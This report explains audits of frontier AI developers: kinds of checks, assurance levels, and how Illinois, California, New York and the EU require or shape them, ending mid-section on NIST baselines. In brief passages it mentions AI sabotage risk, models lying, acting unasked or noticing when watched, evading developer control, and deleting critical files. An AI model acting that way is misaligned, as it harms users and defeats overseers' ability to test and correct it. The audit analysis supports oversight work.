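# Baseline criteria and staged audit schedules for frontier AI safety and security controls

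## What an audit of a frontier AI developer is

An audit of a frontier AI developer is an independent check of the company's claims and practices on safety and security. The auditor compares them with criteria written in advance, using evidence that includes unpublished company material. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Statutes define these developers by computing power and, for the heavier duties, by revenue.

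In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed outside checks of AI companies as of December 2025 and concluded that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist. They did count a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, among the first examples of the lightest form of auditing. METR had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. On September 29, 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, but Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

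Whoever runs a series of such audits has to decide what auditors check, how deeply, in what order and how often. These decisions form a baseline, which is the minimum set of criteria that every developer in a given class must meet, and a schedule. AI companies have little experience with either, so most of the methods come from industries with a longer record, such as financial auditing, aviation and food safety. These methods may fail on a model that its developer replaces within months.

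### Neighbouring kinds of check

ISO, a worldwide federation of national standards bodies, defines an audit in *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far an organisation fulfils the audit criteria. For audits of AI developers, Brundage and colleagues add that the auditor needs deep, secure access to non-public information and must verify the company's own claims as well as its compliance with outside standards.

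A model evaluation is narrower. It measures something about a model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, evaluated OpenAI's Astra before the public release. A test of that kind can show how much help a model gives with a set of biology tasks. It cannot show whether managers read the result before they approved the release, or whether customers got the same version that the testers had. An auditor asks those further questions, and may use the evaluation as evidence. (Usage is loose here: Brundage and colleagues apply the word "evaluation" to any measurement of a model or of the organisation behind it.)

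Certification ends in a formal statement that an organisation meets a published standard. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclose security certifications of the ISO and SOC 2 type (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*), although SOC 2 is strictly an accountant's report on a service company's controls. Certification also requires an audit, so it differs from an audit of a frontier AI developer in its criteria. Security standards of this type apply equally to other businesses, such as payroll companies, and a developer can meet them without anyone assessing whether its model helps people build weapons.

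A regulator's inspection rests on legal power. For example, an official might demand a developer's incident log under a statute and be able to fine the company for withholding it. ISO groups audits by government agencies with audits by certifiers because both are external, but only the regulator can compel a developer to cooperate. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested unreleased models, but these tests were not inspections in this sense because the developers took part voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues report that the tests revealed safety issues, which the developers then addressed before release.

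Internal audit is a function inside the company that examines governance, risk management and controls and reports directly to the board. At an AI developer, internal auditors might compare the minutes of a release decision with the company's frontier AI framework, its published document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and report any gap to the directors. In principle they can see everything, which outsiders rarely can. Gomez and colleagues argue for internal audit functions because of this access. They found little evidence that assurance of any kind yet covered company-wide governance or compliance with these frameworks. Brundage and colleagues reply, in effect, that an internal team is not independent enough to convince outsiders on its own. A board may still reasonably rely on internal auditors, even if their findings would not persuade a sceptical outsider such as an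 insurer.

An auditor's independence can also be unclear in practice. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside Anthropic with access like that of employees. NPR noted that Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic, to promote the use of its AI tools in other companies. Close access and independence are both desirable, but Anthropic seems to have accepted less independence in exchange for closer access.

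### From criterion to remedy

A control is a technical measure or procedure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm. One example is a rule that people must get approval before they copy a model's weights. Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

An audit criterion is a statement of what must be true, precise enough for an auditor to gather evidence and decide whether the developer meets it. "The company protects its weights adequately" is too vague, because two competent auditors could examine the same company and disagree with no way to settle it. A usable version might be "Two named approvers, neither of them the requester, must agree before anyone copies a covered model's weights out of its storage system, and the system must log every copy." ISO lists statutes, published standards and an organisation's own policies among the sources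 of criteria, so a developer's public promise can serve as a criterion, just as a law can.

ISO defines evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criterion and can be verified. The storage log qualifies, but the head of security's remark that everybody follows the rule counts only to the extent that the auditor can check it against something else.

The auditor then compares the evidence with the criterion and records a finding of conformity or nonconformity. If the log shows a copy on March 3 but the approval form is dated March 5, the finding is nonconformity, even if the copy was harmless and both approvers would have agreed to it. The auditor reaches the audit conclusion later, after considering all the findings together. One late form among four hundred copies would probably affect that conclusion differently than forty late forms would.

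A remedy has to address both the individual case and its cause. Here, the developer has to delete the stray copy and change the software so that no copy can start before the second approval arrives. An auditor then has to come back and confirm that the change works. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to have a chance to fix problems before the auditor publishes, which encourages cooperation. But unless the published report records the failure along with the repair, readers may see a clean result and never learn that the control was broken for most of the year.

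### Three tests of one control

Accountants have long distinguished between the design of a client's controls and their operation. A design test checks that a control exists and would work if people followed it. For the copying rule, the auditor reads the policy, looks at the storage system's permission settings and follows one request from start to finish. The auditor also finds out whether the software blocks a copy without two approvals or only sends a reminder, whether one administrator can switch the check off, and whether the check applies to automated jobs that move weights between machines. The auditor may finish within days, but the findings cover only the arrangements in place on those days.

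An operating test checks, on samples from a period of time, whether people followed the control. Here the auditor obtains the log of every copy over, say, six months, draws a sample and looks for two earlier approvals behind each entry. The auditor starts from the log because a search that started from the approval forms would find only copies that somebody approved. If one copy in twenty skipped approval, a random sample of 25 would miss the problem about 28 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 25), and a sample of 60 would miss it about 5 percent of the time.

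An adversarial test is an authorised attempt by testers to make the control fail. They might start from an ordinary researcher's account and try any route to the weights, such as talking a hurried colleague into approving a request, starting a training job that writes a copy into a less protected folder, or searching for old backups. The practice comes from computer security, where companies call it penetration testing. Brundage and colleagues take from that field the lesson that testers often learn more about security from active attack than from a static checklist. The lesson should apply fairly directly to weight storage, since weights sit on computer systems much as other valuable files do. It is less clear whether it applies as well to the behaviour of models.

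None of these tests can replace the others. Staff may ignore a well-designed rule for months, or follow it in all sixty sampled cases while anyone with a researcher's password can still access the backups.

### How sure the auditor is

Accountants also grade how much confidence a reader may place in a conclusion. The *2009 Auditing Handbook A005 Glossary* (2009) defines reasonable assurance as reducing the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and stating the conclusion in a positive form. Limited assurance leaves a greater risk, and the practitioner states the conclusion in a negative form.

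A reasonable assurance conclusion on the copying rule would read roughly, "Throughout the six months, the developer approved copies in advance, in all material respects." A limited assurance conclusion would read, "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the developer failed to approve copies in advance." The second conclusion may rest on only a reading of the policy, an interview and a handful of log entries. When the international standard-setter for auditing revised ISAE 3000, its general standard for assurance work, it put the procedures for each level of assurance in separate columns and placed more emphasis on whether the criteria are suitable, according to IAS Plus' *IAASB issues standard on a broad range of assurance engagements*. Suitability matters because more testing cannot make a conclusion reliable if the criterion is vague.

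AI audits currently provide limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, and their sample conclusion for the lowest describes three weeks of testing through an ordinary API, after which the auditors "found no evidence" that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. They concede that such an engagement would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields; accountants would call it a review. They also warn about what financial auditors call the expectations gap, the public's mistaken belief that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud. Even at the level they treat as reasonable assurance, the auditor assumes the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

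### Safety evaluations, security controls and incident processes

A safety evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what it does with its safeguards in place. Testers typically give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. A developer may add safeguards if a model proves very capable at hacking, or postpone a release if the model lies or does things nobody asked it to do. It is unclear how well the results predict a model's behaviour outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much about a model outside the specific settings of the test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that models increasingly recognise when people are watching them. An auditor therefore has to check both whether the developer ran the tests it claims to have run and whether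 those tests support the developer's conclusion.

Security controls protect model weights, research secrets, user data and the systems that hold them against theft, tampering and disruption. They matter for safety as well as for business, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen. They also warn that a company can guard its public product well while leaving training systems, weight storage or internal code exposed, so an auditor who examines only the product will get far too favourable a picture of the company's security.

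An incident process is how a developer notices that something has gone wrong, records it, contains it, tells the people who need to know and changes whatever allowed it to happen. The cause may be an intruder, a customer who misuses the model, or the model itself, for instance when an AI system permanently deletes critical files. An empty incident log is hard for auditors to interpret, because the developer may have had no incidents or may have failed to notice them. Brundage and colleagues conclude from aviation and other safety-critical industries that near misses are often early warnings, and that people report them only when they are protected from retaliation. Both lessons seem likely to hold at AI developers, though the evidence comes from other industries.

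### The scheduling problem

A baseline that covers these areas can easily include dozens of criteria, and a single criterion can require a design test, an operating test and an adversarial test. Few people can perform these tests. An auditor or audit team needs knowledge of AI evaluation, security and governance, and some criteria also require knowledge of biology or nuclear weapons. Brundage and colleagues describe a small pool of experts, many of whom hold equity in frontier AI companies.

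Outside evaluators also get little time with unreleased models. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra but received four, according to NPR. An independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. These figures are for model evaluations, and a full audit has more to cover.

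The systems being audited keep changing. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of one major model release roughly every 110 days. That estimate may be out of date, but even at that pace, about three releases would fall between annual reports. An audit's conclusions can also become outdated without a new release if the developer gives an existing model a new tool, loosens a filter or replaces a safety classifier. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding that was accurate when made can become misleading within days or weeks.

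Gomez and colleagues judge that the results of checks on models go out of date fastest, those of checks on the surrounding systems (logging, access control, monitoring) more slowly, and those of checks on governance most slowly. They also rate the model checks, which would therefore need repeating most often, as the most expensive and the most disruptive to releases. These ratings are qualitative judgements and are not based on measurements.

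Brundage and colleagues propose matching the timing of each check to how quickly its subject changes: an in-depth review of governance once or twice a year, a review after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring for what changes daily. They add that timing should also depend on the effect on risk, but they give no rule for weighing this against speed of change. Testing every criterion once a year would be too much work for auditors and still too infrequent to keep up with changes in the models, so someone has to decide which criteria auditors test annually, which they can leave for a later year, and which events trigger an early audit.

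## What laws and voluntary commitments require, and from when

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2028. It also limits who may act as auditor and lists what the report must contain, but it does not specify how deeply the auditor must test, what period an audit covers or when the first report is due. California and New York have similar laws, but neither state requires an audit. European Union regulators can examine a model themselves but have no timetable for doing so.

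| Date | Where | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | California (SB 53) | Large developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework; no audit duty |
| August 2, 2026 | European Union (AI Act) | The European Commission can use its powers to evaluate general-purpose models |
| September 29, 2026 | United States (White House document) | Executives of six companies pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator; voluntary |
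| January 1, 2027 | Illinois (SB 315) | The Act takes effect, including incident reporting |
| January 1, 2027 | New York (RAISE Act) | Framework, transparency and incident duties start; no audit duty |
| January 1, 2028 | Illinois (SB 315) | Framework and annual audit duties start; a developer that qualifies later has 90 days before its audit duty begins |
| January 1, 2028 | California (SB 813) | Deadline for the state to publish criteria for designating expert auditors |
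| January 1, 2029 | California (AB 1405) | Deadline for the state to open a register of AI auditors; unregistered auditors may no longer conduct covered audits |
| January 1, 2029 | Illinois (SB 315) | First yearly state report on incidents, with any recommended changes to the Act |

### Which developers Illinois covers, and what the auditor checks

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act on July 6, 2026 (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). Both parties supported it, with votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

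Under the Act, a frontier developer is anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The audit duty applies only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue can come from any business, so a small laboratory owned by a big retailer would count once it trained a large enough model. An independent start-up with little revenue would be exempt from the audit duty, however capable its model.

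The revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a growing company will often qualify on January 1. For example, a company that has already trained a frontier model and first passes $500 million in revenue in 2028 qualifies on January 1, 2029. It needs a framework immediately, but its audit duty does not start until April 1.

Section 10 of the Act requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten topics:

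1. using national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting and applying thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
4. reviewing assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures;
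7. securing unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing the company so that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including models that get around oversight.

A catastrophic risk here is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

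These topics do not yet amount to audit criteria, because each developer decides what to promise under each one. A promise of "appropriate access controls" and a precise two-approver rule would both cover the seventh topic, but the first gives an auditor little to test. The Act also penalises developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks, which gives them some reason to write vaguely.

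About half of the list concerns safety evaluations and what the developer does with the results. Only one entry covers security, and it is limited to unreleased weights. A developer can leave research secrets and user data out of its framework, and the auditor would then have no criterion for them under Section 10.

The criteria can also change during the year. A developer must review its framework at least annually, and if it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. If a developer loosens a commitment in June, its auditor has two sets of criteria for that year and has to work out which one applied to each release.

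The auditor also checks the other duties in Section 10. A large developer must publish a transparency report, including summaries of its risk assessments, whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must send summaries of its internal-use risk assessments to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It must not make materially false statements about its risks or its compliance with the framework. None of these events, including a model release, triggers an early audit.

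Section 10 requires an annual audit of compliance with the whole section. On a plain reading, an auditor cannot examine evaluations one year and leave weight security for the next. The Act does not specify how deeply each topic must be tested, so an auditor could run a design test on every topic each year and rotate the more expensive operating and adversarial tests among topics. Any rotation in Illinois would probably have to take this form.

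### The auditor, the access and the report

An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm with no AI specialists on staff could presumably qualify by contracting with outside specialists. The Act does not provide for any official to approve or license the auditor.

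Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares would count, but it is less clear whether a consulting contract would, or a business relationship like Accenture's with Anthropic. It is also unclear whether the rule covers shares held by individual members of the audit team. The audit report must disclose conflicts of interest among the personnel, which suggests that some conflicts are allowed. This could matter because many experts hold equity in frontier companies.

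The developer must give the auditor all "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and removal. "Materials" plainly covers documents and logs, but it is doubtful that it covers access to a working model or permission to attack the weight storage. An auditor who wants to run adversarial tests should therefore have them written into the contract.

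The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, describe and explain any material deviations, and give any recommendations. It must assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. It must also disclose who did the work, how the auditor managed conflicts of interest, what methods the auditor used and what kind of information the auditor saw, and the lead auditor signs it.

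Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state agency and the Attorney General. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must normally describe what kind of material it removed and why. State officials may see little more than the public does. They can request access to the report, but the developer may make the same redactions, and no clause requires it to hand over an unredacted copy. The Act's drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some unredacted audit reports, because it exempts those held by the state from freedom-of-information requests.

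No clause requires the developer to follow the recommendations, or the auditor to return and check a repair. That check may have to wait for the next annual audit, which another firm may conduct. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can sue. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so a published finding of noncompliance may worry it more than the fine.

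### Whether the audit reaches incident reporting

The auditor examines compliance with "this Section", which is Section 10. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours is in Section 15, and whistleblower protections are in Section 20. Read literally, the Act would let an auditor find a developer substantially compliant even if it had reported its incidents weeks late.

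Two other provisions weaken that reading. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and Section 10 requires the developer to comply with its framework. If the framework commits the developer to notifying the state on time, a late report violates both Section 10 and Section 15. Section 17, on equivalent federal rules, also refers to independent audits of "critical safety incident reporting" with requirements at least substantially equivalent to those in the Act. That phrase makes little sense unless legislators believed the Illinois audit covered such reporting.

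Still, Section 17 is only indirect evidence, and a court could well prefer the plain words of Section 10. A developer can remove the doubt by writing the reporting duty into its framework. An auditor can propose including Section 15 in the audit, since the Act does not prevent a wider one.

### What a first audit can find

The Illinois framework duty and the audit duty start on the same day. An auditor who began work in January 2028 could read the new framework and test the design of the controls behind it, but would have only days or weeks of records made under the framework duty, too few to test whether the controls work in practice.

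The duties to publish transparency reports and submit internal-risk summaries have no start date of their own, so they seem to begin when the Illinois Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, a year before the first audit. California has required frameworks on the same ten topics since 2026, so by then most large developers will have two years of records made under similar commitments. Those records cannot prove compliance with an Illinois duty that did not yet exist, but they can inform the auditor's assessment of internal controls.

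The developer also has some freedom over timing. The Illinois General Assembly required large developers to "annually retain" an auditor but gave no due date for the report, and the 30-day limit for publishing it starts only when the developer receives it. A company might sign a contract in December 2028, receive the report in 2029 and argue that it had met its duty for 2028. It might also hire one auditor in January 2028 and the next in December 2029, which would satisfy the requirement if "annually" means once per calendar year, even though the hires are 23 months apart. A late start would help the auditor by providing most of a year to sample. But if many companies wait, the state will write its January 2029 report, including any recommended changes to the Act, before seeing many audits.

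### Which auditing standards apply

The auditor must work in a manner "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the rules accountants follow when auditing financial statements. Much of their guidance on planning, evidence and professional scepticism also applies to AI audits, but they don't help an auditor decide whether a biology evaluation was hard enough to support a developer's conclusion.

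The Act does not name a standard specific to frontier AI or direct the state agency to write one. An accounting firm might use its profession's general assurance standards, while a specialist evaluator might use AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators. Both could claim to follow best practice, but a reader could not safely compare their conclusions. The required description of methods would at least show how their approaches differed.

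The Act also leaves the level of assurance open. A report on whether a developer "has substantially complied" seems to require reasonable assurance, but the Act sets no minimum amount of testing, and AI audits so far have provided only limited assurance. Auditors may therefore have to sign a stronger statement than their methods justify, unless they qualify it carefully or test more than they do now.

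### Equivalent federal rules

Section 17 lets a developer follow federal rules instead of the Illinois ones. The state agency must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the Act's or stricter. The federal text must also address catastrophic risk in an equivalent way and require independent audits of risk assessment and incident reporting. A developer declares to the agency that it intends to follow the designated text. Illinois then treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets that text, and any failure to meet it violates the Illinois Act.

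A federal agency could create an alternative without a new statute, because a guidance document can qualify. The White House document of September 2026 is unlikely to qualify as long as its audit pledge is voluntary, because Section 17 refers to rules that require an audit.

### California regulates the auditors

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the model for much of the Illinois Act. Both laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same ten framework topics. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish, for each new frontier model, how much third-party evaluators were involved in assessing its catastrophic risks. A developer that used no evaluators could comply by saying so. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, legislators deliberately left out mandatory audits.

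In September 2026 California added two laws about auditors. One of them, SB 813 (final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), creates a voluntary designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognizes as having demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish its requirements and criteria for these organizations by January 1, 2028. Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example over a conflict of interest, a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

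The agency has to consider existing auditing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It will judge auditors and their methods, but SB 813 does not direct it to write a baseline for developers. (An earlier draft, in an analysis from the California State Assembly, also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard".)

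SB 813 states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. A developer might still choose to do so with future lawsuits in mind. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessment of AI risks. At most, the scheme for designating these organisations is the first of its kind, since Illinois had made audits compulsory two months earlier.

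AB 1405 sets mandatory rules for auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. If the agency opens the register only at the deadline, auditors in the middle of an engagement could briefly be unable to continue lawfully.

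Registration mostly requires disclosure. The auditor submits contact details, certifications, a description of its services of up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure that refers to any standards it applies. The state publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. A buyer who wants evidence of competence would need to look for a designation under SB 813 instead.

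On independence, AB 1405 goes further than Illinois:

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Which ties disqualify an auditor? | A financial interest in either direction | Any financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| May auditors check their own earlier work? | No rule | No, if they materially designed, built or operated what they would be checking |
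| May former employees of the developer take part? | No rule beyond disclosure of conflicts | Not within 12 months of a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit |
| May team members seek a job with the developer? | No rule | Not while they take part in the audit |
| Must the report list what the auditor did not assess? | Not expressly | Yes, including material gaps in evidence or access |

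Licensed accountants can satisfy California's independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards, provided the report covers the required subjects. The last row of the table matters for any schedule that spreads work over several years, because a California auditor who defers part of the agreed scope has to disclose the gap in the report. An Illinois auditor must describe the methods used, from which a careful reader might infer the gap. AB 1405 also addresses missing standards more explicitly than the Illinois law, because it requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

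It is unclear how often frontier developers will undergo audits covered by AB 1405. The bill covers audits of controls "necessary for compliance with state law", and registered auditors must list the California laws under which they work. An audit done only for the Illinois Act probably falls outside this definition. But the two states require nearly the same framework, and a developer would naturally want one audit to cover both. From 2029, a combined audit would seem to need a registered auditor. It could also create a conflict over documents, because CalMatters' text of the bill requires auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least 10 years, while Illinois lets developers forbid auditors to copy or remove material. The parties would have to agree on which records the auditor may keep.

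### New York's dropped audit

New York nearly required audits before Illinois did. The law as the governor first signed it required an annual independent audit, with a public summary and a copy for the state, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version does not include the audit.

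The final law gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. MultiState quotes a clause that lets the department consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The department might use this clause to make developers publish more about outside reviews they have already arranged. Using it to require audits would be harder to justify because the clause is about reporting, especially since the legislature removed an audit duty from the same law.

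Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York and California now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. A developer can therefore write one framework for New York, California and Illinois. Only Illinois requires an outsider to check it, but the published report will be just as useful to officials in the other two states.

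### The European Union

European law relies on the regulator's own power to examine models. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the provider has not supplied enough information to judge compliance. The office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks that could affect the EU as a whole. It may appoint independent experts to do the work and may demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2, 2026.

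In the previous section's terms, this is closer to inspection than to audit. The AI Office also has discretion over whether and when to evaluate. It could evaluate one company twice in a year and another never, so developers cannot plan for an evaluation as they can for an annual audit.

Companies that choose to sign the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own testing. A company can do without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched properly and failed to find anyone qualified. Because so few experts are available, companies may need the second exception fairly often. Illinois has no such exception for a failed search, so a large developer there that cannot find an eligible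 auditor breaks the law.

### From pledge to audit criterion

Voluntary commitments fill some of the gaps. The pledge in the White House document, Anthropic's invitation to evaluators from Accenture, and METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report all go beyond what any US statute required at the time. A company can withdraw from or narrow these arrangements without breaking an audit law.

State law can still make such a pledge binding. California and Illinois require a developer's framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess its risks, and they require the developer to comply with the framework. If a company's framework says that outside evaluators will have employee-level access before every major release, California law already requires the company to provide that access for as long as the commitment stays in the framework. From 2028, Illinois law would also require an auditor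 to check whether the evaluators had that access before the release. The company could still remove the commitment, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

The embedded evaluators probably could not perform that check. California's rules bar people who helped design or operate a control from auditing it, and Illinois excludes any firm with a financial interest in the developer. A developer that relies on embedded evaluators may still need a separate firm for its annual audit.

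## How baseline audit criteria are written

Illinois leaves most of its audit criteria to the developer, and California will approve auditors without giving them a baseline to apply. Drafters still have to turn broad duties into statements that an auditor can test. They list the possible harms and the assets involved, then gather requirements from law, standards and the developer's own commitments. They rewrite each requirement as a criterion, set the evidence and the pass condition, and assign it to a tier. Finally, they pilot and revise the criteria. Most of this method comes from computer security and other industries with a long history of audits, and it has little track record at AI developers.

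### From harms to requirements

Audit criteria cover only the harms that their writers list. Brundage and colleagues propose four categories: deliberate misuse of AI systems, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk is much narrower because it requires mass casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Harm that a chatbot does to its users one at a time would fall outside it, so a baseline written only for Illinois could leave out social effects.

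Drafters next list the assets and systems through which each harm could happen. Besides its public product, a developer usually has many other systems, which may include intermediate versions of a model, research models that only employees use, previews for partners, versions fine-tuned for one customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than any customer gets. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for an audit that examines the best-behaved system and treats it as typical. They also want auditors to examine computing hardware, because an undisclosed large training run would still use chips. If the asset list contains only the flagship product, every audit based on it will miss the other systems.

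The requirements come from law, published standards and the company's own promises, which are often the most specific. Recording the source beside each requirement helps because the consequence of a failure depends on it. An incident report filed after 48 hours would meet the 72-hour deadline in Illinois law but break a company promise to report within 24 hours, and readers should be able to tell that the company broke its promise and not the law. If a developer doesn't follow a common industry practice that it never promised to follow, the result may be only a recommendation.

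### From a requirement to a criterion

An auditor cannot test a requirement such as "maintain appropriate access controls" until someone decides who must do what, to which systems and by when. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) handles part of this problem by leaving blanks in many of the controls in its security catalogue, such as the number of days before an organisation disables an unused account. Once the organisation fills in a blank, the value becomes a permanent part of the control, according to NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*.

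Letting each organisation choose its own value works for an agency that manages its own risk, but less well for comparing companies. If one developer chooses seven days and another chooses 180, both can pass. A common baseline has to specify the value, or at least the worst acceptable one. Similarly, on a smaller scale, NIST suggests that organisations that often work together agree on shared values.

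The drafters should also specify what evidence the audit will need well before it begins, so that the developer keeps it. If the developer deletes its access logs after 30 days, an auditor cannot later test six months of access.

The pass condition sets how many failures are tolerable, which affects how much work the audit takes. In the earlier example, where staff skipped one approval in 20, a sample of 60 missed the problem about 5 percent of the time if the auditor allowed no failures. If the auditor allows one, that figure rises to about 19 percent, and bringing it back to 5 percent takes a sample of about 93, which is roughly half as much work again. Some criteria should allow no failures, such as those for protecting model weights, because a thief needs only one copy.

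### How NIST assigns controls to tiers

Few organisations can afford every control for every system, so NIST sorts security controls into low, moderate and high baselines. An organisation first rates the damage from a loss of confidentiality (outsiders read the data), integrity (somebody alters the data) or availability (the system stops working). The highest rating determines the baseline for the whole system. NIST calls this the high-water mark, and justifies it by saying that a failure in one area usually affects the others.

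Theft of an unreleased model's weights could be very serious, and so could tampering, but a day's outage of the system that stores them would mostly inconvenience researchers. The system might therefore be rated high for confidentiality, high for integrity and low for availability, which would put it in the high baseline. NIST would then let the developer downgrade controls that serve only availability, such as some of those on contingency planning. A risk assessment must support the change, which must not weaken the protection of security-relevant information.

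Account management shows what moving up a tier adds. In the listing on myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, a third-party guide to the catalogue, basic account management appears in all three baselines. Automated account management starts at moderate, and only the high baseline includes monitoring accounts for unusual use. Some further measures, such as restrictions on the use of shared accounts, are in no baseline at all, although an organisation may add them. (In a draft of an earlier edition, NIST also gave controls priority codes that showed which to implement first, next and last.)

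After choosing a baseline, the organisation tailors it. It can drop controls that do not apply, set the values the baseline leaves open, add controls for particular threats, or replace a control it cannot implement with another that gives comparable protection. For example, a small organisation with too few staff to separate duties might use more frequent auditing or stronger personnel screening instead.

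Organisations could easily use tailoring to avoid inconvenient controls, so NIST has several rules against this. An organisation must account for every control in the baseline, record its reason for each one it removes and have responsible officials approve the decision. It may not remove a control that the law requires. An auditor can use these records to check whether each missing control has a recorded reason and whether that reason still holds.

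The organisation under audit decides how to tailor the baseline. The US Office of Management and Budget can forbid federal agencies to tailor particular controls, but no comparable body supervises frontier developers. A baseline for these developers would probably need some criteria that they are not allowed to remove.

The baselines' assumptions are a bigger difficulty. NIST says its baselines do not address insider threats or advanced persistent threats (capable intruders who pursue a target over a long period), and that organisations facing either will probably need additional controls. A frontier developer must guard against both, so even the high baseline is only a starting point for protecting model weights. Security levels designed for weights are meant to fill this gap.

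### What ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 supply

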